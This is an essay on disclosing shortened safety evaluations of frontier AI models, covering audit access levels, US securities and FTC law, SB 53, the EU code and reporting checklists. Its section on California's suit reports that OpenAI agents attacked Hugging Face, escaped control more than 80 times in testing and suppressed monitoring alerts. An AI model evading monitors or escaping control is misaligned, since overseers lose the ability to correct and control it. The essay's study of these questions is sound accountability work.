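| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Models with a significant jump in ability | Models with very large jumps, when the release decision depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues believe the levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. They caution that the code is open to interpretation and that they could see only what companies had made public. They describe AL1 slightly inconsistently, saying that evaluators have too little time to design their own tests or repeat failed ones but giving them at least 20 business days.

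Better access can partly make up for a short test. Suppose a model gives a particular one-word harmful answer 0.1% of the time. An evaluator who can only ask questions needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With access to the model's probabilities, the evaluator can read the 0.1% from a single query. This doesn't work for long tasks, where success depends on thousands of words and on what the tools return. Charnock and colleagues add that documentation cannot replace access to a model's internals when testers are searching for a hidden backdoor.

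More access has drawbacks for the developer. Evaluators who can see the probabilities may be able to work out how the model is designed, and a leak of their attack methods would help criminals. The results of a 20-day test can also be out of date by launch if the developer keeps changing the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers can control most of the security risks with contracts, restricted accounts and testing on their own servers, as other industries do.

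For disclosure, the three parts of the scale are more useful than the single label. SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 was close to what AL1 calls for, with the biological filter switched off, but it lasted only eight days. A card that reported "roughly AL1 access" would leave out the shortage of time. It would be clearer to write "black-box access to two checkpoints for eight days, against the 20 business days AL1 calls for".

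### Industry's view and the 2026 pledges

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, gives outsiders a smaller role. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but not replace them, because a company's own staff know its systems best. It describes developers as deciding when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment goes, based on whether they think the work will produce useful results.

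The report distinguishes three jobs that outsiders do. In confirmation, they check the developer's own evaluations by rerunning tests or examining the methods and reasoning. In robustness work, they apply their own methods or attack the safeguards. In supplementation, they provide the developer with expertise or labor. Only the first two independently test the developer's claims. A biologist hired to help write the company's virology questions does useful work, but describing this as "outside experts took part in our evaluations" would suggest an independent check that never happened. A card should say which job the outsiders did.

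Brundage and colleagues agree that companies need strong internal teams, but they disagree with the Forum about who should control the audit. They want auditors to choose their own methods, widen the inquiry when they find something, and be paid in a way that doesn't make them dependent on the company. The Forum's argument about inside knowledge is a good reason to give outsiders more information, but not to let the developer decide how deeply they look.

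In September 2026 Anthropic committed to working with embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match that commitment. Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for external auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

An embedded evaluator could start work long before launch and follow a model across checkpoints, which would ease time pressure. But someone who spends years inside a company may come to share its assumptions. Brundage and colleagues suggest public registers of conflicts of interest and waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. The best evidence that the pledges have changed anything would be published reports that state who chose the auditor, what access they had and what level of assurance the work supports.

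### Auditing without settled standards

An audit opinion depends on an agreed standard. Auditors state that accounts are fair "in accordance with" a named set of accounting rules, and both forms of conclusion in ISAE 3000 refer to criteria. No comparable rules define a safe AI model. A critic can therefore object that an "AI audit" would rely on the authority of accountancy without the agreed standard that gives audit opinions their meaning, and that a formal-looking level of assurance might reassure readers more than a plain test report would.

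Brundage and colleagues concede that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed audit criteria exist. They acknowledge that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit in some fields, but argue that it is still better evidence than a company's self-assessment. For now, they would have auditors check each company against its own policies, the law and industry best practice, and add criteria from experts where these fall short. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of listed American companies. The new body would keep the goals of an audit stable while the methods changed with the technology.

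Even without agreed criteria for safety, auditors can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether its published scores match its records and whether anyone overrode the release procedure. An opinion that a model's risk is "low" depends much more on those missing criteria.

Using a company's own policy as the standard also rewards vagueness, since a company that promises little can easily keep its promises. ISAE 3000 partly addresses this by requiring reports that use special-purpose criteria to warn readers that the information may not suit other purposes. An AI auditor could write, "We checked the company against its own policy, which sets no minimum time for testing." A bank would then know that a clean result did not mean the testing had been long enough.

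## What the law treats as misleading, and what AI laws require

Auditors who overstate what they checked can face discipline from their profession. AI developers answer to no such body, but courts and regulators can sometimes punish them for misleading people. Much of the American law on misleading statements grew out of disputes over shares and advertisements. To see how it might treat a reduced evaluation, suppose a developer planned four weeks of tests, stopped after one week to meet a launch date, and then wrote, "We believe the model is below the threshold," and sincerely believed it.

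### An honest opinion with too little behind it

Omnicare provided pharmacy services to nursing homes. Companies file a registration statement before selling securities to the public, and Omnicare wrote in its filing that it believed it was obeying the law. The federal government later sued Omnicare over alleged kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares also sued the company. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over an untrue statement of a material fact, or over an omitted fact that leaves the other statements misleading, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

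In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. If a chief executive says her televisions have the sharpest picture on the market, and a rival launched a sharper one last month, her statement is false, but if she says only that she believes this, she has told the truth about her belief. Under this part of the ruling, the developer's sentence would be true even if the model later proved to be above the threshold. Adding "because it failed every test we planned" would make the sentence false, since the developer never ran three weeks of the planned tests.

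The Court then rejected Omnicare's argument that a sincere opinion can never mislead. Investors who read "We believe our conduct is lawful" expect some meaningful legal inquiry behind it. If the company never consulted a lawyer, or its lawyers advised the opposite, the sentence may mislead them. But a company doesn't have to disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer had doubts, the company can leave out the doubts.

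The developer tested for a week, so its belief rests on more than intuition. Under *Omnicare*, an investor couldn't win just by arguing that a week is short or that the developer didn't explain its reasons. The investor would have to identify a specific omitted fact that conflicts with what a reasonable reader would assume. The abandoned weeks of testing would probably qualify if they included tests that readers take for granted, such as expert red teaming promised in the developer's own policy. A warning from the head of biology testing that one week was too short to reach a conclusion might also qualify.

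The wording of a stated opinion also affects how much checking readers expect behind it. The Court observed that "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" suggests a closer check than a stated belief that there is enough stock. "Below the threshold" is a judgement against a defined level of ability, so readers may expect more work behind it than behind "we believe the model is safe".

Two other parts of the ruling would help the developer. The Court said that a reasonable investor reads a statement in light of the whole document, including its hedges and disclaimers, so a specific caveat on page 90 might keep a sentence on page 1 from being misleading. A reasonable investor also considers the industry's customs, and the Court accepts in a footnote that consistent industry practice may sometimes be enough basis for an opinion. If every developer tested for only a week, a developer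 could cite that practice to defend its own one-week test. Published testing times currently vary too much for anyone to claim a settled custom.

Justice Scalia agreed with the result but thought the majority read too much into opinions. Under the common law, he wrote, most listeners take "I believe" to mean that the speaker is not vouching for a fact. They may assume the speaker has a reasonable basis only in special cases, such as when a jeweller gives an opinion of a diamond. A developer judging its own model is in a similar position, so the sentence could imply a proper inquiry even on his narrower view. But the majority understood him to also require an intention to deceive, which would be hard to prove against a sincere developer.

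The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Omnicare had misled anyone. Section 11 applies only to registration statements, so it would cover the developer's sentence only if the company repeated the claim in one. The reasoning may matter beyond Section 11 because the Court drew on the general law of misrepresentation, though fraud claims usually require intent.

According to the Court, a company can avoid liability if it discloses the basis of its opinion or makes clear "the real tentativeness of its belief". The developer could disclose its basis by writing, "We believe the model is below the threshold, based on one of four planned weeks of testing."

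### Saying nothing

The developer could also delete the sentence. The U.S. Supreme Court's unanimous decision in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) concerned a company whose subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. An international regulation adopted in 2016 capped sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5% from 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and Macquarie's share price fell 41%.

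An investor sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which covers misleading statements made in connection with buying or selling securities. According to the official summary of the ruling, the rule covers half-truths but not "pure omissions", where a company says nothing and the circumstances give its silence no special meaning. A court must identify a statement before it can ask whether a missing fact made that statement misleading, even if another regulation required the company to disclose the fact. The securities regulator can still enforce that other regulation.

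Under this rule, the developer is better protected if it never mentions the threshold than if it gives an opinion about it without the one-week figure. If it deletes the opinion but keeps "we tested the model extensively for dangerous capabilities", omitting the figure could still make that statement a half-truth.

A law that punishes half-truths but not silence may encourage companies to write less. Omnicare made a similar objection, and the Court replied that companies have strong reasons to keep talking because they want to sell. That reply is persuasive for claims about a television's picture quality, but less so for claims about biological weapons risk. Few customers choose a model because it gives little help with making such weapons, so a company may prefer not to raise the subject. A legal duty to publish certain results addresses this problem more directly.

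### Advertising and the tests behind it

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives consumers broader protection by acting against unfair and deceptive business practices. Under its policy statement (FTC, 1983), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was deceived. If reasonable consumers could understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

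This is close to the reasonable-reader test proposed earlier, and the FTC assumes a less patient reader than the Supreme Court did in *Omnicare*. Reasonable consumers may read only the headline, so accurate text further down, fine print and routine disclaimers may not correct a misleading one. A caveat on page 90 might therefore protect the developer from investors' claims but not from the FTC.

The FTC also judges an advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, so a technical appendix written for evaluators could leave more unexplained than a launch announcement for the public. Companies are not responsible for outlandish misreadings, so a bakery can sell Danish pastry made in America even if a few customers think it came from Denmark.

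The FTC presumes that information about safety is material. In the example, a bank choosing a model could well act differently if it knew that the developer had skipped three weeks of tests. The developer might reply that it only gave an opinion. The FTC generally doesn't act against correct opinions when consumers understand their source and limits, but it can act against an opinion that misrepresents its basis.

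A separate FTC policy (1984) requires an advertiser who writes "tests prove" to have at least the level of support the advertiser claims. If the developer had written "our tests show that the model is below the threshold", it would need tests capable of showing this, and a week of light elicitation might not be enough.

An advertiser needs a "reasonable basis" for a claim even when the advertisement promises no particular kind of evidence. The FTC decides what is reasonable from the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts consider reasonable. For the developer's sentence, the possible harm is severe, and a large company could afford three more weeks of testing, leaving aside the commercial cost of a delay. Both points favour requiring more than a week of testing. Expert opinion is harder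 to apply while evaluators disagree about how much testing is enough.

An advertiser must have evidence for a claim before making it. If the developer finished the other three weeks of testing after launch and found nothing, it would still have lacked a sufficient basis for its claim on launch day, though the FTC might decide the case was no longer worth pursuing.

Applied to different versions of the example, the rules would probably give these results. They are predictions by analogy, not rulings:

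| Facts behind "We believe the model is below the threshold" | Investors, under *Omnicare* | Consumers, under the FTC's policies |
|---|---|---|
| The developer planned one week of automated tests and finished them | Probably not misleading | Depends on whether one week was a reasonable basis |
| It skipped red teaming that its policy promises, and didn't mention this | Probably misleading | Probably misleading |
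| One junior evaluator disagreed with six senior colleagues | Probably not misleading | Probably not misleading |
| It disclosed the early stop only on page 90 | The caveat may be enough | Probably misleading |
| It completed the missing tests after launch, with reassuring results | Still open to challenge for what it left out at the time | Still lacked the evidence at launch, but the FTC may not act |

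The FTC wrote both policies mainly for advertising, and they explain how the agency enforces existing law and don't create new duties. They fit a launch announcement better than a 200-page system card, which a developer could defend as a technical document. That defence would be weaker if the announcement linked to the card and repeated its conclusion.

### California's SB 53

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large AI developers in the state to publish safety information. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It covers "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

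These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage such risks, and then follow it. They must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the report must disclose the results of the risk assessments, the involvement of any third-party evaluators, and the steps the company took to follow its framework. A system card that contains this information satisfies the requirement.

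SB 53 doesn't expressly require a company to disclose how long it tested, which checkpoint it used or which planned tests it dropped. A regulator could argue that the length of outside evaluators' access is part of their involvement, so "UK AISI tested the model" wouldn't adequately describe three working days of access. A developer could answer that naming the institute and summarising its work is enough.

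Under SB 53, shortening a test can also break the law indirectly, if the developer's framework promised more. For example, a developer whose framework guarantees four weeks of biology testing would breach it by stopping after one week, but probably wouldn't if the framework promised only "appropriate testing". SB 53 therefore gives developers an incentive to make vague promises, as does auditing a company against its own policy.

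The more important rule for reduced evaluations is the ban on misleading statements. According to DLA Piper (2025), no frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk, and large frontier developers may not make one about their framework either. The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

The exception requires both good faith and reasonableness. The developer believes its sentence, so it can claim good faith. Whether the sentence was reasonable depends on what the week of tests covered, what the missing tests would have added, and what the developer's own staff thought of the evidence. A court would probably ask much the same questions as in *Omnicare*. The developer would have a stronger case if it had recorded at the time why it thought a week was enough.

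Before passing the bill, legislators added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The attorney general enforces the penalty (Morrison Foerster, 2025). One million dollars is about the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues estimated for a single moderate-assurance audit, so the penalty alone is unlikely to make a large company postpone a launch.

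Developers may redact their transparency documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The statute also requires them to describe the kind of information they removed and explain why, as far as those concerns permit. Public safety could justify hiding which pathogens a test covered, but it would be unlikely to justify hiding how many days the developer spent on it.

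Some critics fear that the ban on misleading statements will make companies avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The compulsory report limits this effect because large developers have to publish their assessments anyway. They can still say less in interviews and blog posts, where they have no duty to mention the subject.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 developers are preparing for it but don't yet have to comply. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have made large developers keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their tests. It also barred them from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in the documents it required.

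Such detailed records would have shown how long the developer tested and on which version of the model, though the public might not have seen them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. In practice, the two states' rules on shortened tests look similar, in that a developer must not mislead people about the test but has no express duty to disclose that it was short.

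A developer subject to Illinois' SB 315 should also check whether that text requires it to report the length of its testing or only to avoid misleading people about it.

### The European code

European rules come closer to requiring disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale help with weapons. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in final form in July 2025, gives these developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Those that don't sign it must show compliance by other means.

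Signatories send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time they put a model on the European market. They may send the full report up to 15 business days later if they act in good faith and supply an interim version. A company can therefore launch in a hurry, but the regulator knows that the first version is incomplete.

In the Model Report, the developer explains how it ran and scored its evaluations, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how results differ between versions of the model. It also describes the access and other resources it gave internal and external evaluators. The code treats time as something evaluators need, so a developer that gave them only a week would have difficulty describing their resources properly without mentioning that limit.

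The final text of the code sets a guideline of at least 20 business days for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, so a shorter period can be acceptable when a test is quick or well established. A developer could reasonably defend spending three days on an automated test, but would have more trouble defending three days for a new kind of red teaming, because the code expects evaluators to have time to design, debug, run and analyse their work.

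Most of this information goes to the AI Office, not to customers. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only if and as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out commercially sensitive details. A developer could therefore tell the regulator about a shortened test while the bank reading its public summary learns nothing about it. The code's disclosure rules make it harder to mislead the regulator, but everyone else has to rely on the regulator to act for them.

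#### Similarly safe models

Signatories generally have to involve independent external evaluators. They are exempt if they searched early and couldn't find qualified ones, or if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full process.

For this second exception, the developer needs to know the reference model well. The new model should create no new routes to serious harm, and it should score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. This can be hard to establish. When Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 scored higher on two biological risk tests, so Anthropic would have had to explain why neither result mattered.

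The reference model needs a full assessment, which should prevent a developer from exempting a series of models by comparing each one with an earlier exempt model. The developer also has to justify the comparison in its Model Report. The AI Office will see this justification, but the public may not, because similarly safe models don't need a published summary.

#### The Commission's powers

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can also require a company to reduce the risks, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

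The Commission can also fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. If the Commission asked our developer how long it had tested for biological risk, and the developer replied only "we carried out extensive tests", it couldn't defend itself by saying the answer was literally true.

### Alleged breaches and the case against OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made one of the first public allegations under SB 53. It accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that it had complied because the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, but it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Ambiguous wording makes such a promise hard for a regulator to enforce.

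California sued OpenAI over its testing in November 2026, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The office says OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous.

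Bonta brought the case under laws that long predate frontier AI, and news reports of the suit don't mention SB 53. One claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other alleges a public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. It also cites more than 80 cases, reported by OpenAI itself, in which the company lost control of agents during tests. These are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

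The state wants a court order, any profits OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Penalties for 400 violations would equal the $1 million maximum for one breach of SB 53. The total could be trivial or very large, depending on how the court counts violations.

OpenAI disputes the state's account. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the allegations.

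Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers about its efforts to test models safely. The case concerns the dangers of the tests themselves and what OpenAI told people about them, not an evaluation that ended too soon. It could still affect how developers describe reduced evaluations. If the court accepts that general consumer law covers such statements, a developer could face a similar claim over a statement like "we tested the model extensively".

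Such a claim would be easier to prove against a precise statement than a vague one. A court can check "we completed all four weeks of planned tests" against the company's records, while "we take safety seriously" gives it little to check. A cautious lawyer may therefore prefer vague wording, even though it tells readers less.

The suit may discourage candour in another way, because Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that admitting a problem helps the people who sue them. But under the rules in *Omnicare* and the FTC's policies, an admission that appears beside the original claim can keep that claim from being misleading. An admission that comes months later may help prove that the claim was misleading when the company made it.

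## What an honest disclosure should contain

Courts and regulators usually judge a disclosure's wording after publication, but researchers and government institutes have drawn up checklists that a developer can follow beforehand. One of the most detailed is STREAM, which Reed and colleagues used to compare three companies' reports.

### STREAM's minimum and full credit

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 reporting criteria, refined with feedback from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The criteria are for benchmarks of chemical and biological ability, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks. Red teaming and trials with human participants need further criteria, though many of these 28 would be useful there too.

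On each criterion, a report gets half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point if it also includes all or most of the further details. The further details earn nothing if the minimum is missing. For example, a developer that says it registered its criteria with a government institute in advance gets no credit unless it also states which results would have changed its conclusion. Only the system card counts, so explaining a shortened test in a separate blog post doesn't help.

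These seven criteria matter most when a developer has tested less than it planned:

| Criterion | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| 2(i) Questions used | How many the model attempted | If the developer shortened the test, its original length and how the developer chose the questions |
| 3(i) Version tested | Which versions, whether any matches the released one, and whether the safeguards were complete | If the released version went untested, an estimate of how its abilities differ |
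| 3(iii) Elicitation | Prompts, sampling methods, tools and scaffold | A detailed description, including limits on computing and the settings used |
| 4(iii) Other conditions | Results with, for instance, different tools or safeguards, or a statement that the developer tried none | Summary statistics, or the reason for trying none |
| 6(ii) Contrary evidence | Which results would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party |
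| 6(iv) Time to consider results | Some statement of how long the safety team had before release | A rough figure, such as dates or a number of days |
| 6(v) Disagreements | Whether any notable uncertainty or disagreement arose | What it was and how the company dealt with it |

McCaslin and colleagues included criterion 6(iv) because they regard a gap of only a few hours or days between results and release as a sign of hurried risk management. In their model answer, an invented company finishes its evaluations by 23 December, its team discusses the results from 1 to 15 January to reach a recommendation, and the company releases the model on 25 January. From these dates, readers can see how long the team had to consider the results and how soon the release followed.

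But this criterion covers only the time for interpreting results. A developer that tested for three days and then spent two weeks interpreting the results could get full credit without disclosing the three days. The elicitation criterion has a similar gap. It requires only methods and settings, although the model answer mentions six researchers working full-time for eight weeks. McCaslin and colleagues do suggest reporting the time spent on attempts to get around safeguards.

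The criterion on contrary evidence can expose a less obvious problem. In the model answer, the company would raise the model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions held:

- The model beat the average expert on two or more benchmarks.
- It improved novices' results by at least 30 percentage points.
- Red teamers got past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- Internal tests showed a major increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
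- Most of an expert panel called for stronger safeguards.

Suppose the company ran out of time and dropped the novice trial, the red teaming and the scenario tests. Only two conditions would remain, so the model would keep its lower rating whatever the results. A developer that drops tests should check whether the remaining tests could still have changed its conclusion, and tell readers if not.

In the model answer on disagreements, three of eight team members dispute the risk rating, and one of them wants another four to six weeks of red teaming before a release decision. A panel of outside experts sides with the majority by two to one. The company's leaders keep the rating but bring forward the next evaluation and strengthen monitoring. This tells readers how much more time one team member wanted and what the company did instead. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7 disclosed that staff would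 have preferred more time but gave neither detail.

High marks on the standard show only that a developer reported its tests well. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a developer can meet it even if its evaluations were badly flawed, as long as outsiders can see the flaws. None of the 28 criteria covers how the testing as a whole compared with the developer's plan.

### What other guidance adds

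*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) fills part of that gap with a checklist derived from 25 earlier papers and refined through interviews with ten experts. Evaluators who use it report how much time they had, whether that was enough for comprehensive testing, whether they could carry out everything they had planned, and which constraints limited the work. They also list anything they deliberately left out.

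The item about planned work is probably the most useful of these. Nobody agrees on how much time is sufficient, so a developer can easily claim it had enough, but its own records would show whether it finished the plan. Only seven of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined specified resources such as access, computing power or time. One interviewee said that time is hard to measure when the work is chaotic, which is a good reason to record dates as the work happens.

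Official guidance is less specific about time. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry, has a minimum list of five items:

- the purpose of the evaluation and the uses it applies to
- the method
- the model and its settings
- the limitations, including statistical uncertainty
- any conflicts of interest

A developer could mention a shortened test under "limitations," but nothing on the list prompts it to do so. The item on conflicts of interest is a useful addition because a company that has announced a launch date has a stake in what its testers conclude.

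In its July 2026 guidance, NAAIMES tells outside evaluators to acknowledge any part of the subject they excluded. It also tells them to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. Otherwise an evaluator could try six set-ups and report only the one with the most convenient score. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, red teaming or trials with human participants.

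*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes requiring researchers who make a safety claim in a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to state which checkpoint they tested, in what environment, with which parts of the system in place, and what uncertainty remains. If they didn't, the conference would treat the claim as "scope-limited". Each accepted paper would also carry a visible label showing its level of disclosure.

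No conference reviews system cards, but developers could adopt the visible label without one. A label for a reduced evaluation should state:

- what the developer planned and what it did
- the dates of the testing
- the reason for the shortfall
- the likely direction of the error
- the narrower conclusion that the remaining evidence supports
- the work still owed, with a deadline
- who made the decision

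### The work, the dates and the reason

The label is only for reduced evaluations, so a test that ran for its full, normal length doesn't need one, even though every evaluation is limited by time. Charnock and colleagues note that short evaluations lack depth and leave evaluators less confident, while long ones can delay a release, and no choice of length removes that trade-off.

The objection does point to a loophole, because a developer that planned only nine days could report "9 of 9". The developer should also give a comparison from outside the plan, such as the 20 business days in the European code or the time it spent on its previous model. Preregistering the plan with an outside body would also stop a developer from shortening it afterwards.

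A disclosure should give the dates of testing and release so that readers can check its other claims. If testing ended on 11 March and the release followed on 18 March, the team had at most a week to consider the results. Dates also help readers work out which checkpoint the testers could have used.

The reason given for a reduced evaluation should be specific enough for readers to judge whether the company could have avoided the shortfall. "Time constraints" only repeats that time was short. "We stopped to meet our launch date" describes a choice, while "our outside laboratory closed for two weeks after a flood" describes an accident that is unlikely to recur with the next model.

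### The direction of the error

Fewer attempts and weaker elicitation usually lead testers to underestimate a model's capabilities, as METR warned in its report on o1-preview. Testers who have no time to read transcripts may instead overestimate them by counting cheating as success. An early checkpoint might be weaker than the released model in one area and stronger in another. A developer that doesn't know whether its results are too high or too low should say so.

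If a developer discloses a change but not its likely effect, most readers have to guess that effect, as they did with OpenAI's single-answer virology test for o3.

### The conclusion, the remaining work and the decision

The developer should also narrow the claim itself, because readers may not discount it enough on their own. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people generally do not discount advice from biased advisers as much as they should, even when they know about the adviser's conflict of interest. A shortened test isn't a conflict of interest, but a reader who finds "below the threshold" followed by "we tested for nine days" must similarly decide how much less to believe, and the developer is better placed to work that out.

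If the developer plans to run the remaining tests, the disclosure should name them and give a date for the results. If the developer doesn't plan to run them, it should say so, because readers may otherwise wait for results that never come.

The label should state the role of the person who approved the shortfall, such as "chief executive" or "head of safety". Readers can then see whether that person was responsible for the tests or for the launch. Naming a senior role also makes it harder to blame a junior evaluator later.

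### Where the label belongs

The label should appear beside every claim it affects and again in the summary. If the summary has a table of verdicts, the label should be in the same cell as the verdict, for example "Not established: 9 of 30 days completed", because people who copy tables into presentations and news stories usually leave out the footnotes.

Under the reasonable-reader test, labels can stay beside the individual results if they wouldn't change what someone concludes from the summary. Longer explanations, such as the full list of elicitation settings, can go in a later chapter. If the launch announcement repeats the claim, it needs its own short version of the disclosure.

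### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to release a model called Heron. The developer planned 30 working days of tests to see whether Heron could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Its testers worked for nine days, from 1 to 11 March, on a checkpoint that the company then trained for another two weeks. They ran 40 of the 200 planned attempts at the hardest biology task, and the checkpoint failed all 40. They had no time for expert red teaming and skipped the cyberattack tests entirely. The head of evaluations asked for a delay, but the chief executive kept the launch date of 18 March.

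The developer could write this misleading version:

> We tested Heron for dangerous capabilities before release. We found no evidence that it crosses any of our risk thresholds.

The developer can defend both sentences if "Heron" includes the checkpoint, but readers will assume that the developer tested the released model in every area its policy covers. The word "any" is particularly misleading because the developer never looked for evidence about cyberattacks.

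A vague version might read:

> We tested an early version of Heron on a compressed schedule and did not cover every risk area. As with all evaluations, our results may not capture the model's full capabilities. We found no evidence that it crosses any of our risk thresholds.

Readers now know that something is missing, but not what it is or how much it matters. The developer has left the conclusion unchanged and can later point to this paragraph and claim that it warned everyone. In the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, a vague caveat reduced trust more than a range did, so this version may not even help the developer.

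An honest version could read:

> We have not established whether Heron is below our risk thresholds. We completed 9 of 30 planned working days of testing, from 1 to 11 March, and stopped to meet our launch date. We tested a checkpoint, then trained it for two more weeks. The tested checkpoint failed all 40 attempts at our hardest biology task, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 7%. We had planned 200 attempts and expert red teaming, so Heron may be more capable than these results suggest. We did not test whether it can help with cyberattacks. Our chief executive approved the release against the advice of our head of evaluations. We will test the released version on biology and cyberattacks and publish the results by 30 April.

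Each change from the vague version gives readers something they can use:

| Vague version | Honest version | What the change does |
|---|---|---|
| "No evidence that it crosses any of our risk thresholds" | "We have not established whether Heron is below our risk thresholds" | Narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports |
| "A compressed schedule" | "9 of 30 planned working days" | Shows the size of the shortfall to readers who don't know how long such tests take |
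| No dates | "From 1 to 11 March" | Lets readers compare the testing with the release date |
| No reason | "To meet our launch date" | Shows that the company could have avoided the shortfall |
| "An early version" | "A checkpoint that we then trained for two more weeks" | Tells readers that the product has changed since the tests |
| "May not capture the model's full capabilities" | "200 attempts and expert red teaming, so Heron may be more capable" | Names the missing evidence and the direction of the error |
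| "Did not cover every risk area" | "We did not test whether it can help with cyberattacks" | Lets a security company see that the gap concerns it |
| No decision-maker | "Our chief executive approved the release against the advice of our head of evaluations" | Identifies who is responsible and discloses the disagreement |
| No further work | "Publish the results by 30 April" | Gives readers a date on which to check |

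The 7% figure is the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate after 40 consecutive failures, assuming independent attempts. If all 200 planned attempts had failed, the bound would have been about 1.5%.

The honest version is roughly 130 words, short enough for the first page of a system card. For the launch announcement, the developer could cut it to "We completed 9 of 30 planned days of safety testing and have not tested Heron for cyberattacks. We will publish the remaining results by 30 April." The biology chapter would still have to explain which results would have changed the company's conclusion.

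### Boilerplate and secrets

Caveats tend to turn into boilerplate when a company has to write them for every model. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with concrete ones. For example, they would ask what experience the question writers had instead of how the developer created the test. A developer can check its own label by asking whether the same text would be true in the card for its next model. The vague Heron label would fit almost any rushed release, but the honest one would be false for any other model.

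Companies will still give stock answers in some fields, such as "No notable disagreements arose," which is easy to copy from one card to the next. Under STREAM, a company without disagreements can get full credit by describing how it would have handled them, and it could reuse that description indefinitely. ISED also warns that overly rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming. Numbers, dates and names of missing tests are the hardest parts to reuse, so they should take priority in a short label.

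Detailed disclosures could also help attackers, for instance by revealing a working way around a safeguard. ISED suggests giving the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer different levels of detail. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer withhold sensitive details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent party, which then vouches for them in the card. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper about assessments done inside AI companies, says that companies should not redact findings merely because they are unfavourable.

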